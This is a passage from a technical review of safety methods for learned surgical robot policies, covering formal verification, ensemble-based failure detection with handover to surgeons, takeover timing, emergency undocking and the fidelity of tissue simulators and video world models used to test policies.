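Three more properties forbid steering down, left or right when that side is bright. Corsi and colleagues wanted to rule out only the most harmful action, so none of these properties specifies what the network should do instead.

Testing cannot establish such a property. Trying every combination in steps of 0.1 would require 3⁴ × 7¹² tests, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million tests a second, the tests would take 13 days and still miss all the values in between.

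Verification programs calculate with whole ranges instead. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 1, gives "up" a score of x and "straight" a score of x + 0.2, and chooses the action with the higher score. "Straight" always wins, but the ranges of the two scores don't prove this because they overlap: "up" ranges from 0 to 1 and "straight" from 0.2 to 1.2. The program therefore cuts the input range into ten equal pieces. In the first piece, where x is at most 0.1, "up" scores at most 0.1 and "straight" at least 0.2, so "straight" wins throughout that piece. The same calculation works for the other nine.

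With 16 inputs, cutting each range into ten would produce 10¹⁶ boxes. Modern programs avoid much of this work by splitting only where the result is unclear and by tracking how each score depends on the inputs. In the tiny network, this tracking shows at once that the scores always differ by 0.2. In the worst case, though, the work still grows exponentially. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) explain in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* that some programs stop at a fixed depth and return "unknown". Corsi and colleagues reduced the image to 16 numbers partly to limit this work.

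### Three policies out of 300

Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies on the hardest colon model, each from a different random starting point. They kept the best 300 from each method, judged by how often the capsule reached the end of the colon and how rarely it hit the wall. They then checked each against the four properties with the verification program VeriNet.

| Property | Ordinary PPO: policies that violate it | Lagrangian PPO: policies that violate it |
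|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up when the upper side is bright | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Do not steer down when the lower side is bright | 246 of 300 | 198 of 300 |
| Do not steer left when the left side is bright | 80 of 300 | 53 of 300 |
| Do not steer right when the right side is bright | 167 of 300 | 161 of 300 |
| Policies that satisfy all four | 0 | 3 |

Training with a cost limit reduced violations of every rule, though only slightly for the right side. Of the 300 constrained policies, 297 still broke at least one rule, so a policy that makes less contact on average can still have dangerous responses. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the policies broke the rule for the upper side so often because the images it applies to were rare in training.

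If the four kinds of violation were independent, about ten of the constrained policies should have passed all four checks. Only three did, which suggests that policies that obey one rule are somewhat more likely to break another.

For one policy trained without constraints, VeriNet found an image with a bright upper side that made the network steer up, which was unsafe. Changing the sixth of the 16 numbers describing the image by 0.18 made the network choose a safe action. An engineer who tested only the safe image would have missed the similar but dangerous one.

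Picking three policies out of 300 does not weaken the proofs, because a proof holds for its network however many others failed. Test scores, by contrast, are affected by selection. The policy with the best score out of 300 is chosen partly for its luck, so it will probably do worse when tested again.

The four properties are weak, however, because a network that always chose "straight" would satisfy them all. Only the earlier selection for reaching the end of the colon excludes such a network. The properties also treat continuing straight beside a bright wall as no worse than turning away from it. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli propose ranking outputs by severity instead of classing them only as safe or unsafe. In the colon, such a ranking could rate "up" as worst, "straight" as intermediate and "down" as best. They tested their method on simulated human-robot cooperation and on image recognition,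 but not on surgery.

### Measuring how much of the input range is unsafe

An earlier study from the same group, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021), measured the size of the problem in a simulated task where a da Vinci arm grips the fat over a kidney and lifts it to expose a tumour. The study used a penalty rather than a cost limit, and the policy lost one point whenever the arm touched an organ or the tip left a permitted workspace.

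The researchers wrote 11 properties, each for one side of the workspace during either the approach or the lift. For each, they calculated the violation rate, which is the share of the input range where the network chooses a forbidden movement. The average was 3.07% for the policy trained with the penalty and 27.02% for one trained without it. The penalty had almost no effect on the task, with an average tumour exposure of 0.41 compared with 0.42, where 1 means the tumour is fully visible.

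The safer policy's average violation rate of 3.07% came entirely from two of the eleven properties. The rate was 9.4% for one and 24.4% for the other, which covers the side facing the spinal column. The researchers had singled out the spine and ribs as structures where a collision could do severe harm. Policies trained with only some of the limits mostly respected those limits, but violated some of the others over as much as 100% of the input range.

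Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This would be true if the robot were equally likely to meet every input, but some inputs are more common than others. If the normal route to the tumour runs through the unsafe 3%, the robot will break the rule every time. In 1,000 simulated runs, the safer policy rarely met the unsafe inputs. This is encouraging, but it is a test result rather than a guarantee, and it depends on the simulation resembling real operations.

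### From one decision to a whole passage

Corsi and colleagues' proofs show only that their three networks never choose one particular action for certain combinations of 16 numbers. This is much narrower than their claim that the policies are "entirely safe".

Those combinations leave out some of the most dangerous views. When the capsule faces the wall head-on, all 16 squares are bright, so no precondition is met and every action is allowed. The capsule always moves forward, so no available action would stop it anyway. The properties also don't cover any image with even one square whose brightness is between 0.6 and 0.8.

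A policy can also obey the rules at every step and still hit the wall. According to the paper, the capsule turns at 0.017 radians per second, or about one degree. At 3 mm/s, the tightest curve it can follow on its own has a radius of 3/0.017 = 176 mm. Suppose it is 10 mm from the upper wall and heading into it at an angle of 20 degrees. Even if the network steers down at every step, the capsule moves another

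176 × (1 − cos 20°) = 10.6 mm

towards the wall before its path runs parallel to it, so it touches the wall. If the stated turning rate is right, the capsule can get round a sharp bend only by letting the wall guide it, which would help explain why the designers allowed 500 steps of contact.

Brightness is also only a proxy for distance. If the camera's automatic exposure halves the image's brightness, the reading from a nearby wall falls from 0.9 to 0.45, which counts as free space under the properties. Blood or stool on the lens could also darken the image. Glare from a wet fold raises the reading and may rule out a turn the endoscope needs. Corsi and colleagues left changes in lighting, fluids, polyps and movements of the colon to future work.

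Proving that a whole passage is safe requires checking many steps in a row, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes from checking single decisions. Programs that check single decisions are the most mature, and only three of the methods in the survey's overview table cover several steps. Multi-step verification starts from a set of possible positions and calculates every position the robot could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each calculation has to overestimate the set slightly to be sure of including every reachable position. These overestimates build up, so the calculated set may come to include positions at the wall that the robot would never reach.

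For an endoscope, such a proof also needs a mathematical description of the image the camera would produce at each position. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the robot's state, so that the program can analyse the whole loop. Its test cases are a braking car in a driving simulator and three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) allows the same state to produce different images. It divides the possible starting states into cells and simulates many random samples from each, which found most of the failures in its experiments. It then uses mathematical analysis on the cells that sampling leaves unresolved.

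Both methods give proofs that cover only the images the network can generate, not every image a real camera might produce. A colon is far harder to model than a road or a pole because it folds, collapses, fills with fluid and changes shape when the endoscope touches it.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) combines constrained training with multi-step verification for mobile robots, which have simpler surroundings than surgical robots. Recent surgical work has mostly used other approaches. *BiliVLA* relies on training labels, Zhang and colleagues rely on constrained training, and *SSP* relies on a filter.

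### Verification compared with a run-time filter

| | Constrained training | Verification before use | Run-time filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The policy's average behaviour | The finished network's response to every input in a range | Each command during the operation |
| What it can catch | Frequent contact in training | Rare wrong responses that tests would miss | A dangerous command from any policy |
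| What it can miss | Rare but severe events | Harm that builds up over several steps, and inputs outside the range | Hazards whose position it does not have |
| Main cost | Longer detours or weaker performance | Computing time that can grow exponentially, and a new proof after retraining | A model of the robot's motion, and tasks left unfinished |

A filter adds little computing time. Hu, Guan and colleagues found in *SSP* that theirs made each decision only marginally slower. Its main drawback is the information it needs, which for an endoscope is the distance to the wall. The brightness properties don't require measuring this distance, but they assume that bright areas are close.

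A simple run-time rule would enforce the four colonoscopy properties without network verification. Whenever the upper squares are bright and the others dark, the software could remove "up" from the list of actions and take the remaining action with the highest score. All 600 policies would then satisfy the properties, including the 597 that failed. However, a policy that often needs correcting may steer badly afterwards, just as filtered policies often failed to finish their tasks. Verification identifies the policies that never need this correction.

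Verification before use can also inform a safeguard at run time. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) maps the input regions where a navigation policy violates its safety rules, then uses that map to design a run-time barrier function. A surgical version could intervene only in the regions where violations were found. The map comes partly from random sampling, so it may miss a small unsafe region, and the resulting guarantee is statistical.

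## Recognising unfamiliar situations and returning control to the surgeon

A policy still produces a command when the scene is unlike its training data, and nothing in that command shows that it is little better than a guess. A safety filter doesn't solve this problem, because a robot that has dropped its needle can keep making stitching movements without breaking any of the filter's limits. Some systems therefore include a detector that recognises unfamiliar situations and returns control to the surgeon.

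### Disagreement between networks

A common detector uses an ensemble, which is a group of networks that engineers train separately on the same data, each from different random starting values. Training pushes all the networks towards the same answers in situations that the data cover. In other situations nothing holds them together, so their answers tend to drift apart. If N networks predict the movements p₁ to p_N, with an average of p̄, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance

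V = (|p₁ − p̄|² + … + |p_N − p̄|²)/N.

Suppose five networks predict how far a gripper should move to the right. On familiar tissue they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 mm, so the variance is 0.004 mm². On scarred tissue they predict −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5 mm, so the variance is 5.2 mm². The average is 2 mm in both cases, so only the variance can serve as a warning.

A warning based on differences between the networks' outputs can be a false alarm, because the outputs may differ when there are several good ways to do the task, such as passing a vessel on either side. The warning can also miss a mistake, because networks trained on the same data may all make the same one.

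### False alarms and missed alarms

Engineers set the threshold by running the policy in known conditions and recording the disagreement. Raising the threshold interrupts the surgeon less often but leaves more failures undetected. The table uses invented rates for 1,000 stitches, 20 of which would go wrong without help.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
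| False alarms | 49 of 980 (5%) | 196 of 980 (20%) |
| Share of alarms that are real | 27% | 9% |

False alarms can also cause harm, because they distract the surgeon from other problems. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore aim to minimise

missed failures + q × false alarms,

where q is the chance that a false alarm leads to a failure somewhere else. In the example, the high threshold costs 2 + 49q and the low one 1 + 196q. The low threshold is better only if q is below 1/147, or about 0.7%. Nobody has measured q for these invented stitches, of course, and it would be hard to measure in a real operating theatre too.

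### Needle insertion in a simulator

Empleo and colleagues built their detector from an ensemble of diffusion policies. The "expert" demonstrations used for training, about 100 in total, came from a program with access to the exact positions of the needle and the entry point. Each network predicts eight steps of motion, and the robot carries out the first four steps of their average. Diffusion policies are meant to avoid blending two good routes into one that runs into the vessel, but this averaging can bring that problem back unless the detector stops the robot first.

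The detector compares the networks' disagreement with a bell curve fitted to runs in familiar conditions. Empleo and colleagues tested it in four situations:

- In 12 runs, the robot dropped the needle at step 8. The detector flagged this only at step 30, possibly because the gripper and the phantom hid most of the needle.
- In eight runs, the camera had a poor viewing angle that was absent from the training data. The detector flagged the scene throughout.
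- In nine runs, the phantom moved before the needle went in. This often raised no alarm, because the training data included many phantom positions and the policy could follow the movement.
- In 27 runs, the phantom moved after the needle had gone in, and the detector flagged this at around step 70.

Disagreement rose in unfamiliar scenes, but Empleo and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, so these results don't show how reliable the detector is. For each situation, they applied the test to the highest disagreement among all the runs, so step 30 may be when the most uncertain of the 12 runs triggered the alarm. They also didn't hand over control after an alarm, but let the policy continue to see what it would do.

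A model-free control barrier function serves as a second defence in case the detector misses a problem. It can stay on while the surgeon steers, so it could also help during a hurried takeover. It was tested only on a recorded movement, because the simulator could not correct the arm's velocity more than once a second.

### Asking for help with soft tissue

Thompson and colleagues tested a complete handover on a da Vinci Research Kit, with a person finishing the task by remote control. Their policy, DeformerNet, compares the current shape of a piece of tissue with a goal shape and computes how to move the gripper holding the tissue. They trained five networks only on a simulated soft box, then used them on chicken muscle and bovine tissue.

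The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials under favourable conditions, but in only one of 15 trials with a poor grasping point, an unfamiliar tissue shape or a goal that required several kinds of movement in sequence.

The variance itself turned out to be a poor predictor of failure. Its change after the first step worked much better, because the networks usually moved closer to agreement in trials that went on to succeed. The system therefore asked for help if the variance failed to drop by a set amount. In 40 new trials, half on each tissue, the threshold for the gripper's position gave these results:

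| | Robot asked for help | Robot did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Help needed | 19 | 2 |
| Help not needed | 4 | 15 |

The detector was right in 34 of the 40 trials (85%). The robot would have succeeded in 47.5% of the trials without help. Having a person finish the task after each request for help raised the success rate to 95%.

That 95% partly reflects the person's work, since the person finished 23 of the 40 trials. A robot that always asked for help could have scored 100%. Thompson and colleagues also report that the system allowed autonomous work in about 78.9% of trials, but that percentage covers only the 19 trials that needed no help, 15 of which the robot did without asking. Overall, the robot worked without asking in 17 of the 40 trials and failed in two of them. The system missed two of 21 failures, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 27%.

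Most of the alarms were correct partly because failures were so common. If only 2% of tasks needed help and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

The position threshold worked on bovine tissue even though Thompson and colleagues had calibrated it on chicken. It worked less well on a new task with two arms, where the robot asked for help seven times in ten trials but needed it only once. A threshold based on the gripper's rotation made no errors in that task, but it had given twice as many false alarms as the position threshold in the main trials. Both thresholds apply only to the first step, so neither would detect tissue slipping out of the gripper later.

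### Failures that leave the networks in agreement

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) adapted Thompson and colleagues' detector to different policies and compared it with other methods. They used 320 failed and 80 successful runs from four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real da Vinci Research Kit with synthetic tissue.

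Disagreement among three networks detected 32.2% of the failures. It detected 19 of 20 dropped needles, but only 3 of 40 cases of simulated blood on the lens and none of the 20 cases in which the needle slipped in the gripper. Networks that receive the same degraded image can all output the same wrong movement.

Huang and colleagues' detector checks whether the scene responds normally to the robot's commands. It uses a world model (a learned simulator) trained only on successful demonstrations. Given a few past images and the commands that followed, the model learns to turn random noise into a compact description of a likely image four steps later. During an operation, the detector runs this process backwards on the image the camera recorded. The score is the squared distance of the result from the centre of the noise distribution, which is small when the scene responds normally and tends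 to be large when it doesn't.

With a camera near the instrument's tip, this method caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs, but with a fixed camera farther away it caught only 46.2% of failures. Even with the close camera, it caught 87.8% of the failures that the policies made on their own, compared with 98.7% of those the researchers caused deliberately. Failures during an operation would probably be more like the ones the policies made on their own.

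On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began, so the detector recognises failures already under way rather than predicting them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same limitation in its own monitor, Sentinel. The paper also uses separate detectors for erratic behaviour and for steady behaviour that makes no progress. A robot that steadily repeats a useless movement may show no disagreement.

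### What conformal prediction promises

Huang and colleagues set their threshold by conformal prediction. For each task, they recorded 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of the 20 runs' highest scores, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first and causing a false alarm.

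The threshold comes from the highest score in each run, so the 5% limit applies to the whole run rather than to each check.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration includes only successful runs. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. If all 19 runs happened to have unusually low scores, the threshold would be too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

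Sangalli and colleagues used the same principle to put a range around a forecast. Their network takes 64 video frames of pituitary surgery and predicts the direction and length of the instrument's movement over the next eight frames. They measured the network's errors on six patients, chose a range wide enough to cover a set share of those errors, and tested it on four other patients. Over 20 repetitions with reshuffled data, the range for direction covered the true value 69.8% of the time on average, against a target of 70%.

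Achieving this required a range of directions 112° wide. Covering direction and length together was harder, because a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other. Two separate 70% ranges contained both values only 43.8% of the time. Allowing each range half of the permitted errors raised this to 67.8%, but widened the range of directions to 212°, more than half a circle. A robot could hardly use such a forecast to predict where another instrument will be, and 70% is a low target for safety.

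The guarantee still requires new cases to be interchangeable with the calibration cases. Sangalli and colleagues argue that random sampling of the video sequences satisfies this condition, but even many sequences from six patients provide little evidence of how a seventh will differ. Coverage for movement length varied by about 13 percentage points between repetitions, which the researchers attribute to instruments leaving the scene.

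A patient with scarring, heavy bleeding or unusual anatomy violates the condition more seriously. Even if the calibration data include such patients, the 5% limit on false alarms applies only to the average over all patients, so the rate could be far higher among those with scarring.

### How long a takeover takes

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. *STITCH* (2024), which describes a suturing robot, assumes that a surgeon is ready to take over "at a moment's notice". *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) calls time the most crucial factor in a handover, but finds that researchers rarely assess handovers in automated surgical tasks.

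In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) measured takeover times on a da Vinci console, although the task was driving. Fifteen drivers typed on a phone with their heads outside the console while a simulated car drove itself. An alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. On average, the drivers first moved the controls after about 2.7 seconds when they avoided a collision and 2.8 seconds when they didn't.

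Drivers who reacted quickly did not have clearly better outcomes. Those who could answer more questions about the scene had fewer collisions in two of the four scenarios, though the link was not statistically significant overall. Touching the controls is therefore a poor measure of readiness. A surgeon also needs to know what the instrument is holding, which step comes next and why the robot stopped.

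Suppose a detector takes 0.98 seconds to raise the alarm and the surgeon takes another 2.7 seconds to move the controls. A robot that kept moving at 4 mm/s would travel almost 15 mm in that time. The robot therefore has to make itself safe before the surgeon takes over.

More automation can make it harder for the surgeon to take back control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself, and for the other half it only highlighted possible conflicts. When the software missed a conflict, the students with more automation took longer to fix it.

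Experience may not shorten the delay before a person intervenes. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study outside surgery, experienced supervisors stepped in later than novices because they gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Surgeons at a console may also lose track of the room. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* (2023) reports that these surgeons cannot clearly see the patient, the robot's arms or the team.

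Most evidence from surgery concerns other kinds of takeover. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) tested a robot that moved the camera during live procedures. A surgeon with 27 years of experience never took over the camera, while one with five years did so four times. With only one surgeon at each level, the study provides little evidence about the effect of experience. Surgeons also have more time to react when a robot misdirects a camera than when it misdirects a knife.

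The delay is much longer if the team has to reach the patient directly. In simulated cardiac arrests, *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (2026) found that detaching the robot took 21 seconds with a da Vinci and 41 seconds with another system. Practice reduced the time to start chest compressions from 58 to 32 seconds over three rounds. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (2024) describes a team that cut its time to switch to open surgery by 55% over 20 simulations.

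### Hold, withdraw or release

Until the surgeon takes over, the robot can hold its position, withdraw the instrument or release what it is gripping. Each of these can be safe or dangerous, depending on what the instrument is doing.

| Situation | Hold | Withdraw | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument in open space | Usually safe for a short time | Usually safe along the path it came in by | Nothing to release |
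| Needle halfway through tissue | Moving tissue pulls against the needle | May tear the tissue | Lets the needle move with the tissue, but it may be lost |
| Gripper closing a bleeding vessel | Keeps the vessel closed | May tear the vessel | Bleeding starts again |
| Cut vessel that nothing is closing | Bleeding continues | Makes room for another instrument, but bleeding continues | Does not stop the bleeding |

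Holding a needle still can injure tissue that moves with breathing. If the tissue moves by 6.4 mm and resists with 0.2 newtons per millimetre, a rigidly held needle pulls on it with up to 1.3 newtons. Letting the arm give way when the force rises reduces the pull, but would be a mistake if the gripper were pressing on a bleeding vessel.

Surgical teams already face these choices when they remove a surgeon-controlled robot in an emergency. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026, *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*) asked an international panel of 52 people who work with surgical robots to agree on the steps. All 40 who voted on the question agreed that an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. Nearly all agreed that the team should straighten instruments and release them from tissue before removing them. If the team cannot control the bleeding,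 or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, the panel advises removing the instruments immediately.

The panel agreed least on whether the surgeon should stop operating as soon as the team decides to remove the robot, even if a vessel is still bleeding. Seven of 41 panellists voted against stopping immediately. These votes are expert opinions rather than measured outcomes, but they suggest that one fixed emergency response would not suit every situation.

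Release must also be possible when the robot has failed. According to *Standardising robotic system setup* (2025), staff can open the tip of an instrument with a hexagonal key and, if the power fails, move the robot's cart with a manual lever. The cart cannot move away while any arm is attached to its tube.

*The robotic PIANO* (2026) recommends declaring a handover plan for every automated function, along with its operating conditions, its uncertainty and the surgeon's right to override it. The right response to an alarm changes during a stitch, so the robot also has to track which stage it has reached. An alarm often means that the camera image is no longer reliable, so the robot should choose its response using other signals as far as possible, such as the gripper's position and force, and the last stage it confirmed before the alarm.

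## Testing in simulation and checking the simulator

Testing a surgical policy on a real robot is slow because someone has to calibrate the robot and cameras for each task, reset the scene by hand after every attempt and run the attempts one at a time (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*). A simulator avoids most of this work, and errors such as perforation can occur in it without hurting anyone.

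Developers train policies in simulation because learning by trial and error can take a huge number of attempts. They also use simulation to provoke rare failures, such as a dropped needle, and to compare versions of a policy before trying the best ones on a robot. They may also offer the results to hospitals and regulators as evidence of safety. A crude simulator can still be useful for training, because later tests on the robot will expose a bad policy. But when the simulated results are the evidence of safety, errors in the simulator make that evidence less reliable.

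### How simulators model tissue

The simplest simulators treat every object as rigid. SurRoL, where Hu and colleagues tested their safety filter, originally worked this way. Its physics engine calculates contact and friction between hard objects such as needles, blocks and grippers. This is enough to simulate moving a block between pegs, but not lifting tissue.

The finite element method divides an organ into thousands of small blocks, usually tetrahedra, and gives each one a stiffness. When the organ deforms, the program calculates the forces at the corners of the blocks and uses those forces to move them. *ORBIT-Surgical* (Yu, Moghani and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for soft objects. SOFA, an open-source toolkit behind the LapGym laparoscopy tasks, also uses it, and researchers have used SOFA to simulate the colon.

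Finite-element models use material properties that a laboratory can measure, but their results also depend on the size of the blocks that make up the simulated tissue. Oh, Yee and colleagues (2026) found this when they simulated a rabbit's appendix in *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints*. The software's automatic setting divided the appendix into a few large blocks, and the model would not drape over the gripper's jaws, however soft they made the material.

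Position-based dynamics is faster. It represents tissue as particles that must satisfy simple rules, such as staying a fixed distance apart. At each step, the program moves the particles freely, then corrects their positions until they roughly satisfy the rules. Suppose two particles should be 10 mm apart and a pull has separated them by 12 mm. If each correction removes half the error, 1 mm of stretch remains after one correction and 0.125 mm after four. The simulated tissue therefore becomes stiffer when the programmer allows more corrections, although the number of corrections doesn't correspond to any property of real tissue. Newer versions reduce this problem by linking each rule to a material stiffness.

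Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026) chose position-based dynamics for *CRESSim-Neo* because it can simulate tissue, blood and thread together at high speed. In their view, finite elements are often too slow for robotics, and so is the material point method, which follows particles of material but calculates their motion on a grid. According to Zbinden and colleagues, a later extension of SurRoL uses the material point method for soft tissue, and another platform, SurgicAI, models the suture thread as a deformable body.

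A world model doesn't require anyone to specify the tissue's stiffness, because it learns from recordings how tissue usually looks when an instrument pulls it. The surgical world models described below predict video frames from the robot's commands, but they don't predict forces.

The table combines these descriptions with a platform comparison by Yu and colleagues and task counts from *Surgical Gym* (2023).

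| Platform | Physics | Tasks | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurRoL | Rigid bodies; a later extension adds soft tissue | Ten, including needle picking and camera control | No soft tissue in the original version |
| LapGym | Finite elements, through SOFA | Twelve laparoscopy tasks | No fluids; 77 frames per second with a soft object, against 2,048 for ORBIT-Surgical |
| ORBIT-Surgical | Finite elements and particles on a graphics processor | 14, including needle handover and inserting a tube into a model vessel | No cable stretch in the robot and no cutting |
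| SurgicAI | Deformable thread | Suturing | Engineers have to specify the material's properties |
| CRESSim-Neo | Position-based particles | Demonstrations include lifting tissue, suction of blood and ultrasound scanning | Attaches tissue to the tool in the lifting task |
| Cosmos-Surg-dVRK | Learned video prediction | Four suture-pad tasks and three steps of gallbladder removal | No forces; sometimes shows impossible successes |

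### Gripping without friction

A real gripper holds a needle by friction, which is difficult to simulate, so many simulators attach the object to the gripper once the two are close enough. Xu and colleagues measured how much this shortcut hurts performance. They trained some needle-picking policies in a simulator that attached the needle when the gripper came within 2 mm, and others in one that calculated contact and friction.

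The best policy of each kind did about equally well in its own simulator, with success rates of 82.0% for attachment and 83.5% for friction. On a real da Vinci Research Kit, the attachment policy succeeded in 58% of 50 attempts and the friction policy in 86% of 50. The attachment policy often closed the gripper near the needle without touching it.

Testing each policy in the other simulator revealed the fault without a real robot. Averaged over three trained versions, the success rate of the attachment policies fell from 76.5% to 34.2% when they had to grip by friction. The friction policies fell only from 81.3% to 70.7% in the attachment simulator.

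Researchers still use the shortcut because soft objects are even harder to grip in simulation. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026), which builds on SurRoL, attaches an object when the gripper's position and movement meet conditions based on observations of real robots. Oh and colleagues also needed an attachment rule, because the simulated appendix slipped out of the gripper in all 15 attempts with friction alone. The gripper held it in 13 of 15 attempts with their rule, and the calculation became unstable in the other two.

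The rule does not simulate slipping, tearing or excessive pressure from the jaws. Likewise, if the simulator fixes a needle to the gripper, the needle cannot slip, so a policy could pass any number of tests without encountering that failure.

### Testing policies inside a video model

Cosmos-Surg-dVRK started as a general video model from NVIDIA. Zbinden and colleagues trained it further on 3,036 recordings, about 13 hours, of a da Vinci Research Kit working on a suture pad. Given one camera frame and the robot's next 12 commands, it generates the next 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds of video. The policy under test then receives the last generated frame and chooses its next commands. After the first step, the model works only from images it generated, so errors can build up.

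The researchers tested three policies, π₀, GR00T N1 and GR00T N1.5, each halfway through training and again at the end. The four tasks were picking up a needle, handing it from one gripper to the other, pushing it through the pad and tying a knot. Each of the six versions made ten attempts at each task on the real robot. The model then simulated each attempt three times with different random seeds, starting from the first frame of the real video. This gave 240 real attempts and 720 simulated ones.

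A second network, trained on 2,310 labelled clips, checked the simulated videos for task completion and for physical impossibilities, such as a gripper passing through an object. A video counted as a success if the task was completed before anything impossible happened. The network agreed with the two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

With this automatic judge, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.756, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This figure combines all four tasks, which differ in difficulty, so a simulator that reflected only the difficulty of each task could produce a high correlation without distinguishing good policies from bad ones. Within single tasks, the correlations were between 0.64 and 0.73, but each was calculated from only six versions of the policies. With so few points, an observed correlation of 0.64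 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.96.

The researchers also measured how badly the simulator misranked policies. For each policy, they took the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator placed in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, but the simulator predicts 70%, 75% and 40%. It has swapped the first two, whose real rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the ranking error is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3 = 0.13. Cosmos-Surg-dVRK's average ranking error was 0.10, which makes it useful for discarding clearly weaker policies.

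The simulator also overestimated success rates, by 15.3 percentage points on average. In some of its videos, the needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. With a 15-point bias, a policy that really fails 30% of the time would appear to fail about 15% of the time. Correlation and ranking error would not reveal a constant bias, because adding 15 points to every score changes neither.

Training on failures reduced the optimism, because a model trained only on successful grasps is unlikely to show a needle falling. When the researchers left failed attempts out of the training data, the bias in human ratings rose from 14.0 to 32.5 points.

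The automatic judge scores task success and has no label for torn tissue, so a stitch that pulls far too hard can still count as a success. Damage after the task is complete does not affect the score either, because the first recognised event decides the result. Judging safety would require separate labels, and some injuries depend on forces or heat that a video does not show.

### Pig gallbladders

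The evidence on real tissue is much weaker. Zbinden and colleagues trained a second version of the model on 16,506 recordings of gallbladder removal on pig organs. They tested one policy, a single-camera version of SRT-H, on two clipping tasks and one cutting task, three times each. The real robot succeeded in seven of nine attempts, and the simulated robot in eight.

A simulator that always showed success would have scored nine out of nine, only one more than the simulator tested. The test also used a single policy, so it can't show whether the model ranks policies correctly. The gallbladder recordings contain successes and recoveries from mistakes, but no failed attempts. Leaving out failures had more than doubled the bias on the suture pad, so a model trained without them may well overestimate success on tissue.

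### Successors in 2026

In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine kinds of robot. They trained a model called Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator on 32 sets of recordings. To test it, they replayed recorded commands and compared 72 generated frames, about seven seconds of video, with the real ones. The generated frames were less accurate for tissue than for benchtop scenes.

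These comparisons work pixel by pixel. A needle covers few pixels, so a missing needle would barely change the score, even though it would ruin a stitch. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not assess whether instruments are in the right place or whether contact with tissue is plausible. Their recordings also show mostly successful work.

Researchers used the earlier Cosmos-Surg-dVRK simulator to decide which versions of a new policy to try on the robot. This is a sensible use of an imperfect simulator because ranking the versions wrongly only wastes laboratory time.

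In August 2026, Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues released *Cosmos-H-Dreams*, which runs fast enough for a person or policy to control live. It is trained to imitate a slower model's 35 refinement steps in fewer steps. On the same four suturing tasks, the combined correlation was 0.696 and the ranking error rose to 0.23. Simulated success rates were now 12 points too low, rather than too high.

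The combined correlation of 0.696 masks large differences between tasks. The correlation was 0.67 for picking up the needle and 0.77 for pushing it through the pad, but −0.39 for the handover and −0.24 for knot tying. In the last two tasks, policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot, though each figure again comes from only six versions. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues trace the errors mainly to thin, overlapping objects. Where the thread crosses itself, for instance, the model may generate a false shape for it. They advise against replacing the slower model with this one for delicate two-handed tasks.

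All these models need recordings of the robot's commands as well as video. *SurgTransfer* (2026) instead learns a representation of actions from video alone. This could make far more video usable for training, but testing a real policy would still require a reliable mapping between that representation and the robot's commands.

### A close match that did not carry over

A retractor is a hand-held instrument that keeps a wound open. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take over a retractor from a surgeon, using 1,500 simulated demonstrations and no real ones. They tested the policy in 50 simulated positions and in 50 that two surgeons chose on a model abdomen. The policy's software masks the camera image, blanking out everything except the retractor.

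The researchers then removed one feature at a time. "Exposure kept" means the wound stayed open after the robot took over, as the surgeon had set it.

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the real robot | Exposure kept on the real robot |
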